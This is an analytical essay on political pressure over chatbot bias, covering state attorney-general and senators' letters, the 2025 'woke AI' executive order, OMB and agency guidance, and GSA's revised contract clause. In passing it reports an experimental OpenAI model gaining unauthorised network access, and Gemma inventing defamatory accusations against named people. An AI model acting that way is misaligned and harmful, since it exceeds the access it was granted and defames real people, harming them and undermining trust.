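Bailey had a stronger argument about advertising. A company that sells its chatbot as neutral while training it to disfavour one party is making a false claim about a product, and consumer-protection law exists to prevent such claims. His first question to Microsoft was whether it designs its algorithms to disfavour people for their political affiliation, which critics on either side would like to know. But he doesn't quote any promise by Microsoft in the letter, and infers the deception from the ranking.

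The letter comes close to coercion on the factors courts use. Bailey had the power to investigate, wrote in an accusing tone, and mentioned legal consequences. His stated purpose in the press release was to resist "censorship targeted at our President", which makes the letter harder to see as routine consumer protection. In his favour, he asked for records and did not order the companies to change an answer. How the companies understood the letter is unknown. The word "voluntary" would help him little, since the commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it also claimed to be giving advice.

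Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called Missouri's claim "related but logically opposite" to Jordan's. Jordan feared that officials had made AI companies suppress too much, while Bailey complained that the companies had failed to suppress a criticism of the president. A company could learn from the two letters which politicians to avoid offending, but not a consistent rule for its chatbot to follow.

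### Gemma's false accusation against a senator

On 29 October 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing about the Biden administration's jawboning of technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Google vice president Markham Erickson that Google's Gemma had invented child-rape allegations against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck and had claimed that she defended him. Gemma is a family of models that developers can download and build into their own products. Erickson answered that language models are known to hallucinate and that Google was working to reduce the problem. In the exchange published by Capitol Releases, Blackburn told him to "shut it down", though the hearing was about officials who had pressed companies to take things down.

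Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive the next day with another example. According to her letter (Blackburn, 2025), someone had asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape, and it described a non-consensual relationship with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Both the accusation and the trooper were invented, she had actually run in 1998, and Gemma's links led to error pages or unrelated articles. She asked how this had happened, what Google did about political bias in training, which safeguards had failed, and how it would remove the false material, and she gave the company until 5 p.m. on 6 November to answer. She called the output defamation but cited no statute and threatened no penalty.

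Fortune (2025) reports that Blackburn made the complaint public on Friday, 31 October. The same day, Google announced in posts quoted by VentureBeat that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for developers, because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface. Google also sent Blackburn a written reply, known mainly from her second letter, of 19 November. In that letter, Blackburn (2025) correctly objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies already built into other products. She added that Gemini did not invent the accusation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent it.

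That inference is weaker than it looks. In *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, a Center for Data Innovation commentary, Castro found that only the smallest model in the newest Gemma generation gave the false answer. It has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and is built to run on cheap hardware such as phones. A model that small stores few reliable facts about any senator, and a leading question can prompt it to make up a fluent answer. Google couldn't have given the model Gemini's knowledge, but might have trained it to decline questions about crimes by named people.

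Blackburn also saw a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". Her letters cite answers about her and Starbuck but none about Democrats. When Castro asked the small model the same question about several Democratic senators, it gave nearly identical answers. His test is rough because he does not report how many senators he tried or how often, but it makes the right comparison and suggests that this model slandered politicians regardless of party.

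The falsehood was wrong whether or not the model was biased, and defamation law has a standard for judging it. Starbuck had sued Google in Delaware on 22 October, a week before the hearing, over 22 statements by its AI products, including that he had shot a man and taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware law, a plaintiff must show that a defamatory statement about him reached a third party who understood its defamatory meaning, and that it caused injury. A public figure must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not contend that the statements were true. The ruling is preliminary, because at this stage a Delaware judge takes the complaint's allegations as true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably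 win.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against its executives' political opponents. This is weak evidence, like Gemini's account of its own instructions, but he and Google can argue over it in court, under rules that neither of them wrote. Neither Trump nor Bailey could bring a comparable case over a low ranking, however unfair they thought it.

### Letters without a threat

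Two weeks after Missouri's letters, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts also wrote to the companies. Markey (2025) urged Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to fight the executive order on "woke AI" that Trump signed that day, 23 July 2025. He argued that the government was using its purchasing budget to change what private companies say. Under the law described in *Vullo*, his letter is plainly persuasion, because he did not demand documents, set a deadline or mention a penalty, and as a senator in the minority he could have done little to punish a refusal.

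Markey called the claims of left-wing bias "factually baseless", but his evidence against them was questionable. He cited research about misinformation on social media, which has little bearing on chatbots, and a post in which Grok said that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Like Starbuck, he treated a chatbot's account of its own training as an admission.

Two days later, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report carried in The Star, found that several leading providers had so far stayed silent about the order. Markey had predicted the difficulty, writing that the companies had to choose between their principles and the administration's "wrath". Their silence contrasts uncomfortably with Google's quick response to Blackburn, but the requests were unequal. Google had almost nothing to lose by taking a small model off a developers'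 website, while fighting the president could put its government contracts at risk.

Officials also write to AI companies about matters unrelated to political bias. On 3 August 2026 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), including Missouri, wrote to OpenAI about an experimental model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. Whether a model entered a network without permission does not depend on anyone's politics, so an attorney general can demand an explanation without taking a side in a political dispute.

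### An investigator as one critic among others

*Vullo* protects the right of officials with investigative power to take part in these disputes, but they still hold that power when they write to a company. Even if Bailey had softened every sentence of his letter, Microsoft's lawyers would have known that he could sue.

Longino's norm of tempered equality is more demanding than the First Amendment, since power can affect whose criticism is taken seriously even without coercion. Starbuck says he began complaining to Google in December 2023. An employee contacted him the same day, but he says the falsehoods continued for nearly two more years. Senator Blackburn raised Gemma at a hearing on a Wednesday, and Google had removed it from AI Studio by that Friday. Fixing the several products Starbuck complained about is harder than removing a model from one website, and his allegations remain unproven.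 Even so, a private person comparing the two cases would probably conclude that Google takes a senator's complaints more seriously.

The argument for letting officials investigate is that critics need the evidence. A subpoena might have produced the instruction behind Gemini's pictures, for example. But companies hand the documents to the investigator, who then chooses what the public sees. Jordan's committee holds thousands of internal documents on foreign pressure, and critics without subpoena power can't check whether the excerpts the committee publishes are typical. If an attorney general asked companies to publish their guidelines instead, every critic would have the same evidence.

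Blackburn's first letter quoted both the question and Gemma's answer, so Castro could ask the same question about Democratic senators and publish a result that counted against Blackburn's claim of bias. Bailey also published his question, but he asked the companies to send their explanations to a post office box in Jefferson City.

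## The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" and its implementing memo

A government that buys a chatbot can put its demands in the contract, not just write to the company as an attorney general can. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump called these the Unbiased AI Principles. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memo M-26-04 on how to write the principles into contracts.

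### The complaint and the two principles

The order, as published by the White House, opens with Trump calling diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. DEI is the usual name for policies meant to help groups that have faced discrimination. Trump said that in AI it includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in a model's output, discrimination, and using concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". The list combines the distortion of facts, which almost anyone would object to, with concepts that many scholars defend. A model can hardly answer a question about unconscious bias without using the concept.

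Trump gave three examples and named no company. One was Gemini's pictures of popes and Founding Fathers. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. In the third, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Conservatives complain about all three faults, and Trump gave no figures on how often they occur.

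The order's rules are much calmer in tone than the complaint that precedes them. *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) is a podcast discussion of the text from soon after Trump signed it. In it, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said he suspected that different people had written the complaint and the rules. He noted that the definitions section covers "agency" and "LLM" but not "DEI" or "woke".

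The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user has asked for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

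Trump told OMB to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Rozenshtein concluded that a company that shows users its system prompt counts as neutral, which he said makes the requirement much less severe. His reading is probably too generous, because the exception for judgements that users can find out about applies to the rule for developers, while the ban on manipulating answers in favour of a dogma has no exception. Google might therefore have satisfied part of the neutrality principle by publishing whatever instruction produced its pictures of diverse Founding Fathers, but the pictures would still have failed on historical accuracy.

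Trump also told OMB to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors room for different approaches, and make exceptions for national security systems. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, and presented the order as a rule about the government's own purchases.

Every new contract for a language model must require the vendor to comply with both principles. If the vendor breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. That charge could far exceed the price of the model, since by 2025 some companies were selling their chatbots to agencies for a dollar or less.

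### What the memo tells agencies to ask for

OMB issued its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo treats compliance mainly as paperwork. An agency must collect enough information from a vendor to judge whether the model meets the two principles.

Agencies must request four items from every vendor:

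- an acceptable use policy, which describes proper and improper uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency may ask for more information when its planned use calls for it, such as when the public will use the chatbot. It can then request system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It can also ask which outputs the vendor's filters block, which training took place abroad, and what the vendor changed to satisfy governments other than the federal government. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, takes that to include state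 regulations as well as foreign ones. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, including tests with prompt pairs, which are questions that differ only in one detail, such as the party of the politician they mention.

OMB tells agencies that, where practicable, they should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also tells them to take into account that resellers may know less about a model than its developer does.

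Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. New contracts had to include the requirements at once. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend. Contracts should describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

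*Prompt Governance?* (2026), an academic study of rules for system prompts, points out that the memo makes disclosing the prompts optional. The memo also lists prompts under training and leaves them out of its passage on evaluations. According to the study, this implies that reading a prompt is enough to know what it does, which is doubtful. On the podcast, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, recalled that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many readers would have thought that instruction harmless, but in July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

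Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate their own models and supply their own scores. She is right that M-26-04 does not require an independent test, although it supplements an earlier OMB memo that she says does require one. She also complains that users' reports go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is true of reports made through the vendor's channel, but OMB separately requires each agency to set up a reporting process for its own staff. Reports made through either channel do not have to be made public, so an employee who reports a slanted answer may never learn that many others have reported the same thing.

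### From "dogmas such as DEI" to any viewpoint

OMB copied the truth-seeking principle word for word. It copied the neutrality principle almost word for word, but dropped "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". The rest of the memo does not mention DEI or any of the concepts on Trump's list. In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Axios noted that the word "woke" appears only where OMB cites the order's title, and thought the guidance resembled the government's usual handling of high-risk contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring described the memo in terms of disclosure in a note to clients, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

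Despite the omission, the order still binds agencies and names DEI as a dogma, and neither document gives another example. David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, said to reporters about its targets, "Really DEI is the main one," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But contracting officers work from the memo and the clauses that departments base on it, so a vendor whose contract follows the memo can argue that it never agreed to a special rule about DEI.

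The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter dated 8 May, moved further from the order's wording. It contains a contract clause under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This wording protects conservatives and progressives equally. It also changes what a vendor has to prove, because Trump and OMB prohibited judgements that developers build in intentionally, whereas the clause applies to how the model behaves. If a model leans left because of its training data and no one intended it, the vendor could comply with the order's rule for developers and still breach the clause.

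The clause also omits the exception for disclosed judgements. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the vendor can no longer excuse a slanted default by disclosing it. The letter repeats the exception when it defines the principles for the department's own staff, so a vendor might argue that the exception applies to the clause too, although it isn't in the clause's wording.

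A ban on disfavouring any viewpoint also conflicts with truth-seeking if taken literally. DiResta gave the example of the false belief, held by many people, that vaccines cause autism. A truthful answer disfavours that belief. An agency could resolve the conflict by applying neutrality only where the facts are uncertain or the dispute is about values. It would then need to decide which disputes qualify, as a company must when it writes a chatbot's guidelines.

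### Departments apply the order

Departments have carried out the order slowly and in different ways. In February, the Department of the Interior (2026) issued procedures for buying AI. The Energy Department's letter came about eight weeks after OMB's deadline. HUD (2026), the housing department, announced an instruction on 20 May.

The Energy Department's clause applies where AI is a main part of a purchase, and contractors must pass it on to their subcontractors. For now the department has exempted the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, because it has not worked out how to apply the policy to research. Vendors must test for political bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. The government must approve the test questions, but the clause is so garbled that it is unclear whether the vendor or the department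 writes them. Either way, the department is involved in the testing, which partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation.

If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can send the vendor a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. A vendor that misses the deadline may lose payment on the affected work, have some of its system's functions suspended, receive a poor mark in its performance record, or lose the contract. Agencies consult the performance record when they consider later bids.

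In guidance issued on 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's acquisition office told buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). One helps the office that needs the AI choose which disclosures to require, another lists the documents for bidders to send, and the third provides contract language. Buyers may adapt all three to the risk of a purchase, so two departments could hold the same model to different standards of neutrality even though OMB gave both the same principles.

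No public report shows an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model failed the Unbiased AI Principles. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators that a company selling the government an untruthful model would face "pretty harsh" repercussions. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any. The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain, but it used a separate statute on supply-chain security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. An agency might have rejected a bidder because its model was slanted without announcing the reason.

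Another reason for the lack of cases is that most of the leading companies already had contracts when OMB issued its memo, and agencies need to change those contracts only where practicable. Hickok calls this a "massive loophole" and cites xAI's agreement to supply Grok, which runs for 18 months from September 2025.

### What the government may demand as a buyer

The main defence of the order is that the government, like any buyer, may choose what it buys. Rozenshtein also liked most of the truth-seeking principle, since it encourages companies to build models that indicate when their answers are uncertain. He would have cut the word "objectivity", whose meaning philosophers have disputed for centuries.

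He defended neutrality in a limited sense. He argued that no model can be free of every value, but that a model can be tolerant and open to a wide range of opinion, and a democratic government may reasonably prefer one that is. He worried that readers of the order would think engineers could deliver a stricter neutrality. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes his written conclusion that the principles are reasonable "if imperfectly articulated" and that the order is probably constitutional.

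Rozenshtein's legal argument starts from the government-speech doctrine, which lets the government take sides when it speaks for itself, although the First Amendment restricts what it may do to other people's speech. By extension, it may buy tools that suit its message. His main precedent is Rust v. Sullivan (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. Organisations that took the money could still offer that counselling separately, with other funds.

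The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits this power. The government doesn't have to give a company a contract, but it may not require the company to give up its freedom of speech to get one. Rozenshtein mentioned a dispute over federal money for fighting AIDS abroad, in which the government required the groups it funded to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. He misremembered the condition as promoting abstinence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2013 because it reached beyond the funded programme to what the groups professed as organisations.

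The order is therefore easiest to defend if it affects only the copy of a model the government buys. Rozenshtein reads it that way and says a company remains free to sell the public a "WokeGPT". The Energy Department's clause supports this reading, since it covers systems a contractor provides "under this Contract".

In practice, the rules for government purchases can also affect the models the public uses, because agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a company usually develops one model for many customers. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that companies might block sensitive topics, treat the president's orders as authoritative sources, or train on articles that deny climate science. If they did, a student asking ChatGPT about climate change would probably get much the same answer as an official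 at the Environmental Protection Agency. The article also acknowledges that companies might change little except how they describe their models. It appeared four months before OMB's memo, which lists no forbidden topics and calls mostly for documents and test results. Companies still face commercial pressure to please the administration, though. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) also predicted that the government's buying power would affect the wider industry.

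How far the effects spread depends on what a company changes. A company can give each customer a different system prompt at little cost, and Rozenshtein expected companies to comply this way. He thought they would struggle to remove an ideology from the vast body of text used in basic training. DiResta pointed to the stage in between, fine-tuning, when a company trains the model to behave as it wants. The Energy Department can require "model or configuration adjustments" at the vendor's expense if it finds systematic bias. A vendor that has to retrain may decide that a separate government version isn't worth the money and release the altered model to everyone. Rozenshtein conceded that large effects on ordinary users would strengthen a First Amendment case.

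The disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. Courts let the government require businesses to publish factual and uncontroversial information about their products, such as food ingredients. Rozenshtein thinks system prompts fall into this category, and a buyer has an obvious reason to ask for them. The defenders also claim that disclosure helps everyone, but this is true only if agencies share the documents with outsiders, and OMB does not require agencies to publish them.

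In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the order is not itself neutral because it rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. Brookings went further and called the policy top-down censorship that violates the First Amendment. On Rozenshtein's theory, the order could be lawful even if Jain is right, because a government choosing its own tools may favour a viewpoint. If a court decided that the order regulates companies' own speech, however, its reference to DEI would be hard to defend. OMB's version would be easier to defend because it omits that reference.

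### Who decides whether a model is neutral

Longino's norm of shared standards requires public criteria that bind both sides, and the order partly provides them. Anyone can read its two principles and use them against a product the administration likes. In August 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen used them against Grok, arguing that its antisemitic answers disqualified it from government use. Weeks later, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, nevertheless agreed to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency. The groups then wrote to OMB again, as FedScoop reported in *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*.

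A GSA official said that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. That finding may be right, since the groups relied largely on output from the public version of Grok, and xAI could have sold the government a version that behaved better. But the groups could not check the finding without seeing the tests, and they asked GSA to publish its assessment. They also asked OMB to suspend Grok until it had completed a full review. Public Citizen (2026) was still pressing the complaint in February, and Hickok, whose organisation had joined the complaint, wrote in March that the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

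Kratsios's answers to senators did not clarify what neutrality means. Senator Markey asked him whether a model would violate the policy if its output stated that its makers had intentionally trained it on conservative ideology. Kratsios replied that it would if it "wasn't truth-seeking or accurate". His answer covers only the first principle, truth-seeking. Under the second, neutrality, a developer who secretly trains a model to favour conservatives breaks the rule even if everything the model produces is accurate. Kratsios avoided discussing any particular model, so the advocacy groups were wrong to treat his reply as an admission about Grok.

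Vague terms give more power to whoever applies them. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), a paper on how AI models reason about identity, argues that people can always dispute what "political bias" and "truthfulness" mean, so the order turns contracting into a way to discipline developers with progressive aims. No contract terminations are known, which counts against the idea that officials have done this openly. A company could still quietly change its model in advance to avoid trouble. The Brennan Center notes that Trump had recently threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's rocket company SpaceX after the two men fell out, so a vendor might reasonably worry about how officials would use their discretion.

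Tempered equality is harder to satisfy, because the administration wrote the standard and its agencies judge compliance. Presidents do not have to invite public comment on executive orders. This order also ends with the usual statement that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a vendor could not sue merely because an agency ignored Trump's instruction to leave room for different approaches.

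A vendor has some protection under an individual contract. The Energy Department must act reasonably, give written notice and allow time for correction, and a vendor can dispute a termination under ordinary federal contract law. The department would then have to produce the answers it considered biased and explain why they breached the clause, which is the kind of argument Longino's norms call for. But the vendor would be suing a customer it hopes to keep. Rozenshtein doubted for the same reason that any large AI company would challenge the order itself, and one person who discussed it with Route Fifty asked for anonymity for fear of retribution. Companies had a chance to dispute the wording of GSA's own contract clause when the agency drafted it in 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted some of the public's comments.

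## The federal contract clause rewritten after public comment, 2026

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause that applied Trump's executive order on "woke AI" to its vendors. GSA asked for comments, rewrote the draft in June, and asked for comments again. The final version, which took effect on 19 October, left out most of the original wording about ideological neutrality. This is the best evidence so far that a government can respond to criticism in disputes over chatbot bias.

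### How the neutrality wording changed

GSA wrote clause 552.239-7001 largely to protect government data, for example by barring vendors from training models on what federal employees type into them. It released the first draft on 6 March, shortly after the government's public break with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define the duties of vendors that use AI in federal contracts. GSA planned to add the clause within weeks to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

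The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included about a page of neutrality provisions. They repeated the order's Unbiased AI Principles and again named DEI as an ideological dogma, although OMB had dropped that example from its memo three months before. Agencies could test a system at any time with their own benchmarks (standard tests for scoring a model) and did not have to show the vendor the data or methods. If an agency ended a contract because the system did not follow the principles, the vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of removing it.

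GSA published the second version of the clause on 17 June. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, quotes the neutrality wording of that draft. Will, a reporter for FedScoop, quotes the final clause.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | The model "must be truthful" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
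| Neutrality | No favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favouring "ideological dogmas" | No equivalent |
| Built-in judgements | No intentional partisan or ideological judgements | Same ban, now listing methods such as training data selection and system prompts | No equivalent |
| Government tests | Government's own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Government's own benchmarks, with disclosure only to explain a finding against the vendor | Right to test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" |
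| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Removal costs | Vendor pays, with no cap | Vendor pays if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The June draft softened the penalties but required vendors to "ensure" that a model met the principles, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts", which is partly a return to the first draft. GSA also shortened "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", so the clause no longer refers specifically to the fault in Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers. Under the final version, the government can now suspend a model without pointing to a performance problem.

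Another provision in the March draft would have affected vendors' values more directly by barring a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain their models. Such policies are part of a chatbot's value specification, and the provision would have overridden them in the government's copy. The trade association pointed out that models also refuse to give instructions for building weapons, and asked whether those refusals counted as discretionary. GSA dropped the provision in June. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, welcomed the change in a statement (EPIC, 2026).

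### The objections

Many critics complained that vendors could not know what neutrality required. The trade association, then called the Coalition for Government Procurement, made this point in March in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. Its president, Roger Waldron, wrote that scholars disagree about many historical and scientific questions, so a demand for "the truth" might have no single answer. He called the undisclosed testing a "black box". He also feared that an agency could use a good-faith dispute about ideology to leave a contract early and charge the vendor for moving to another system. States increasingly require companies that deploy AI to test it for bias against demographic groups, and the law firm Baker Botts warned that a federal official might treat that testing as prohibited ideology.

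By August the association was making the simpler argument that no vendor can guarantee truthful answers, because every language model makes factual errors. It also objected that many vendors only configure a model that another company has trained. These vendors can change the system prompt, but most of a model's slant comes from training they did not do and often cannot inspect.

ACT, a group of small software developers, attacked the ban on building in ideological judgements more sharply in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). Nobody can train a model on everything, so developers always select their training data deliberately, and ACT concluded that the ban would put virtually every model in violation. That conclusion goes too far, because a developer can select data deliberately without doing so to favour a party. But the draft gave vendors no way to prove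 why they had selected their data, and a company building on someone else's model would not know the reasons.

The largest companies were particularly worried about being held responsible for other people's models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the June draft, including some from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. Palantir, which sells software that runs models made by others, called it "irrational" to hold such a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make rules for the whole government. Nvidia was concerned about developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The draft would have required vendors to pass its terms on to these developers, who might never see government data and could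 not comply. Microsoft was also concerned about open and third-party models.

In joint comments, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the nonprofit Upturn argued that the government could decide for itself what undefined terms such as "objectivity" meant, and then press developers to change their models to suit the administration in power. They wanted GSA to keep the privacy protections and delete the principles.

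### Which objections match a change

Several requests appear in later versions. Waldron had asked in March for notice and a chance to correct faults, and the June draft required written notice before a vendor became liable for removal costs. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would also have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding and fix the problem. The June draft left the maximum charge blank, to be filled in for each contract. The association objected that bidders could not set prices without knowing the maximum, and the final clause fixed the cap at 25 percent. The association also asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" on truth instead of an absolute duty, and got "reasonable efforts".

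The association had asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" with objective, testable criteria. GSA instead removed the terms without replacing them, which is closer to what EPIC and its partners had requested. The deletion also resolved ACT's complaint about training data. But the clause still includes "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity", two of the three terms that EPIC and its partners had called undefined, and does not define them.

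The removal of DEI from the clause in June is harder to attribute to commenters. Waldron had mentioned it among the subjective standards he opposed, but OMB's memo already omitted it. GSA may have changed its clause to match the memo.

The final clause includes part of what Nvidia wanted but none of Palantir's main request. Vendors pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had proposed. Fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights, are exempt from the requirements on foreign control. Models with only published weights are not, even though Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had signed a letter urging the government to protect such models.

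ACT had also asked GSA to describe its tests when it signs a contract and to set a reasonable minimum period for fixing faults. In her account of the final clause, Will mentions neither request. GSA dropped much of what vendors had to promise about neutrality but kept nearly all of the government's powers to check their compliance.

### The reasons GSA gave

GSA explained the changes only in general terms. In a notice to vendors about the March draft, GSA (2026) promised to consider relevant comments but said it would not formally respond to them. After the final version came out, a spokesperson told Will that the agency had listened to stakeholders to cut duplicated paperwork, clarify definitions and duties, and improve "commercial workability". The agency does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions.

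None of this explains why GSA dropped the neutrality principle. GSA could have decided that the principle was too vague to enforce, that vendors could not achieve it, that its wording invited political abuse, or that it was sound but belonged in another document. Each reason would lead to different behaviour. For instance, if GSA thought only that the wording was redundant, its officials might keep judging models by the order's definition.

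The changed text satisfies much of Longino's norm of uptake. GSA responded more than once to specific faults commenters found, even though none of the five questions it put to them in June asked about neutrality. Its stated reason also partly addresses vendors' complaint that the clause was unworkable. But the public can see only that the wording changed, not whether anyone at GSA now thinks differently about what a neutral chatbot is.

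Critics acknowledged the improvements to the clause. ACT praised the narrower scope of the June draft, and EPIC listed the improvements before asking for more. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed several revisions and then turned to the remaining problems. After the final version, CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries said the reduced clause would do much less harm. People on both sides had adjusted what they said in response to each other, which is rare in arguments about "woke AI".

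The final clause requires less than the president's executive order, which still directs agencies to require both principles in new contracts. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality terms. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who greeted the change with that word. She said GSA's options were limited while the order stood, and that the revisions reflected how unworkable the order's requirement was.

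### Argument or market weight

Vendors gave GSA arguments and also warned it of consequences, sometimes in the same comment. One argument was that no current model can guarantee the truth, which anyone can check. Some companies also warned that they might sell to the government through channels other than GSA, which is a use of economic power. GSA had good reason to listen to both the arguments and the warnings, because it can't buy anything through a contract that no vendor will sign. Still, under the norm of tempered equality, a sound objection should count equally whether it comes from Microsoft or from someone with nothing to sell.

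Neither explanation fully fits the results. If market weight had decided the outcome, Palantir and Nvidia should have done better. Tillipman had no product to withhold, yet the final clause contains a definition much like one she proposed at GSA's public listening session in July. Her definition was a three-part test for whether a record reveals how the government works and so deserves protection. It solved a drafting problem for GSA without reducing any of the government's powers, which probably made it easy to accept.

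The most important change here is the deletion of the principles. The trade association wanted them gone mainly because of risk and cost, and the digital-rights groups because of political misuse, so the deletion alone doesn't show whose reasons persuaded GSA. GSA's references to "commercial workability" suggest that the vendors' reasons weighed more. Digital-rights groups do not seem to have made any request on neutrality that vendors opposed, so nobody knows whether EPIC would have succeeded alone.

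Vendors' influence may also have protected some free speech. A company that can afford to lose a contract is better able to resist government demands about the opinions its chatbot expresses. This benefit depends on the company's interests happening to match the public's.

### Who spoke for users

Anyone could comment on the June draft, which GSA published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. GSA set a deadline of 3 August for comments and held a listening session on 14 July. By early July, the notice had about 4,000 views and five comments, according to its record, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The March draft had reached a narrower audience because GSA announced it in a notice it called "a courtesy to industry".

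The questions GSA asked in June were also mainly for companies. In one, GSA asked whether readers understood how to pass the clause's terms on to subcontractors. A clerk who uses a government chatbot every day, or a pensioner who receives a letter it drafted, would have had little to say about that but might have had a view on what counts as a slanted answer. EPIC and its partners spoke for users' interests in privacy and accuracy, but users did not choose them as representatives.

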